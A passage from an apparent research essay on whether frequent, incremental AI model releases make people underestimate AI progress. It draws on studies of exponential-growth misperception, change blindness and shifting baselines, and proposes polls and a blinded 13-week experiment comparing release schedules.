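| 5 | 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | about 440 | about 8,100 |
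| 7 | 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | about 320 | about 8,100 |

Everyone's forecasts were far too low, and splitting the same growth into smaller steps made them worse. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the first few differences between neighboring numbers, and those differences shrink as points are added. But they found that students who saw few points were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the others, just more willing to write down a large number.

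The experiment is relevant to AI releases because it held total growth fixed and varied only the number of steps. But the students saw the whole series at once, while a ChatGPT user meets one model at a time over months. The result also concerns numbers that grow exponentially, such as time horizons in hours. The ECI rises by a similar number of points each year, so people reading an ECI chart shouldn't make the same error.

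In a companion study, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people judged exponential growth considerably better when the numbers fell instead of rising, though even with numerical series only about a quarter met the statistical norm. A chart of the falling price of achieving a fixed score may therefore convey the pace of AI better than a chart of rising time horizons.

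Vision research shows that people can miss a gradual change completely while their memory updates to match it. In Hollingworth and Henderson's *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, some participants failed to notice that a scene was rotating in small increments, but they reliably noticed when it jumped back to the starting view in one step. A similar test for AI would be to have someone use a year-old model for a day, as Gostev did. The experiment involved looking at a picture for minutes, not judging a model's abilities, so it suggests this test but can't predict the result.

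Reference points also move over much longer periods. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It compared the number of tweets about the weather in each county and week with local temperatures since 1981. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold, but not after more than five consecutive years of similar cold. They seemed to judge normal weather by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

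People stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, but their mood did not adapt in the same way. Moore and colleagues measured the tone of tweets that didn't mention the weather and found that unusual temperatures still made it more negative after five to ten years.

This is good evidence that reference points move, but it does not show that frequent releases distort perception. If people judged AI against the models of two to eight years ago, every new model would look astonishing. Release frequency matters only if the reference point moves with each release. The gain over the models of a year ago is the same on any schedule, but the gain over the previous model shrinks as releases become more frequent.

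Newcomers may have no memory of earlier conditions to compare with the present. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* reviews studies of how different generations perceive the environment. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who saw water quality and supply getting worse was over 70% lower in younger generations than in older ones. Other studies found almost no difference between generations, and older people may misremember the past. Someone who first used a chatbot this year similarly has no memory of GPT-4, but that is a lack of knowledge that would exist however often new models were released.

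How much evidence people need may also depend on the direction of the change. *When Small Signs of Change Add Up* reviews research on when people decide that everyday fluctuations amount to a lasting change, and finds that they judge declines and improvements differently. Pacific Standard's *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out* describes ten studies by the psychologists O'Brien and Klein. In the first, 239 people read eight scenarios of gradual change and said how many signs would convince them that the change was lasting. They needed fewer signs for a decline than for an improvement.

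If people see better AI as a change for the better, they will be slow to accept that a run of small gains is real and quick to read one weak launch as a slump. This pattern fits August 2025 fairly well. But people who fear AI may see faster progress as a change for the worse, which would reverse the bias.

### Surveys before and after launches

The press reaction to GPT-5 shows what commentators thought. To find out whether launches change public opinion, researchers need to ask a representative sample the same question about the pace of progress repeatedly. Many AI polls instead measure worry or excitement, and people can become more worried without thinking that progress has sped up.

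The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly asked how important AI will be by 2040, which is a rough substitute for asking how fast people think AI has been improving. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the public's average answer barely changed, while superforecasters, who presumably followed the releases more closely, raised theirs much more. If small steps mainly misled the people who watched every one, the closest followers should have changed their answers least. The result fits better with the public not knowing about the progress than with frequent releases distorting perception, but a forecast for 2040 is very different from a judgment of last year's pace.

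Even a well-worded poll would have trouble isolating a launch's effect on public perception. Between two polls of 1,000 people each, the share who say AI is advancing quickly has to change by about 4.4 percentage points to exceed normal sampling error. And with major releases every few weeks, pollsters rarely have a quiet month to use as a baseline.

Pollsters could get around this by separating the number of launches from how far the frontier moved. July 2026 had unusually many launches and no new record, while November had a large rise in the top ECI score. Estimates of the pace should have risen in July if launches drive opinion, and in November if the models themselves do. A poll that asks people to compare today's best AI with both last year's and last month's would also show which reference point they use.

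### An experiment with the same models on different schedules

An experiment could test for distortion directly by giving people the same progress on different schedules. Researchers would choose 13 models that span about a year of progress, preferably open ones that no company can withdraw. Participants would use an assistant for their own work for 13 weeks without knowing which model it was using. Everyone would start on the weakest model, and the last group below would stay on it throughout.

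| Group | Real updates | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 12 | Every week from week 2 to week 13 |
| Medium steps | 3 | Weeks 5, 9 and 13 |
| One large step | 1 | Week 13 |
| Announcements only | 0 | An announced "update" every week, with no change to the model |

The researchers would also vary the names at random within the first three groups. Some participants would see whole numbers, some decimals and some meaningless codes. This makes nine combinations, plus the group that gets only announcements.

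In week 13, each participant would estimate how many tasks the current assistant could do out of 100 of their own that the first assistant failed. The researchers would then run both models on tasks the participants had saved, and graders who don't know which model produced which answer would count the true number. The gap between the estimate and the true number is the participant's error, and the difference in average error between the small-step group and the large-step group is the distortion. A similar comparison would show the effect of the names.

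If small steps hide progress, the small-step group should give the lowest estimates of progress, even though all three groups end on the same model. If launches make progress seem larger than it is, the group with empty announcements should report gains that never happened. Both effects could appear in the same experiment.

If answers typically vary by 20 points from person to person, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 256 people per group, or about 2,560 across all ten groups. Participants also need to be able to see a difference between the models. Wildeford doubts that typical voters on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, can tell a good model from a great one. After the main question, each participant should compare answers from the first and last models side by side. If people can't tell those two apart, their other answers can't be used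 to judge the effect of the release schedule.

The experiment would compress a year of model releases into thirteen weeks, so participants would remember the first assistant better than ordinary users remember last year's. It would probably understate any distortion caused by forgetting. Running one set of groups for a full year would show by how much.
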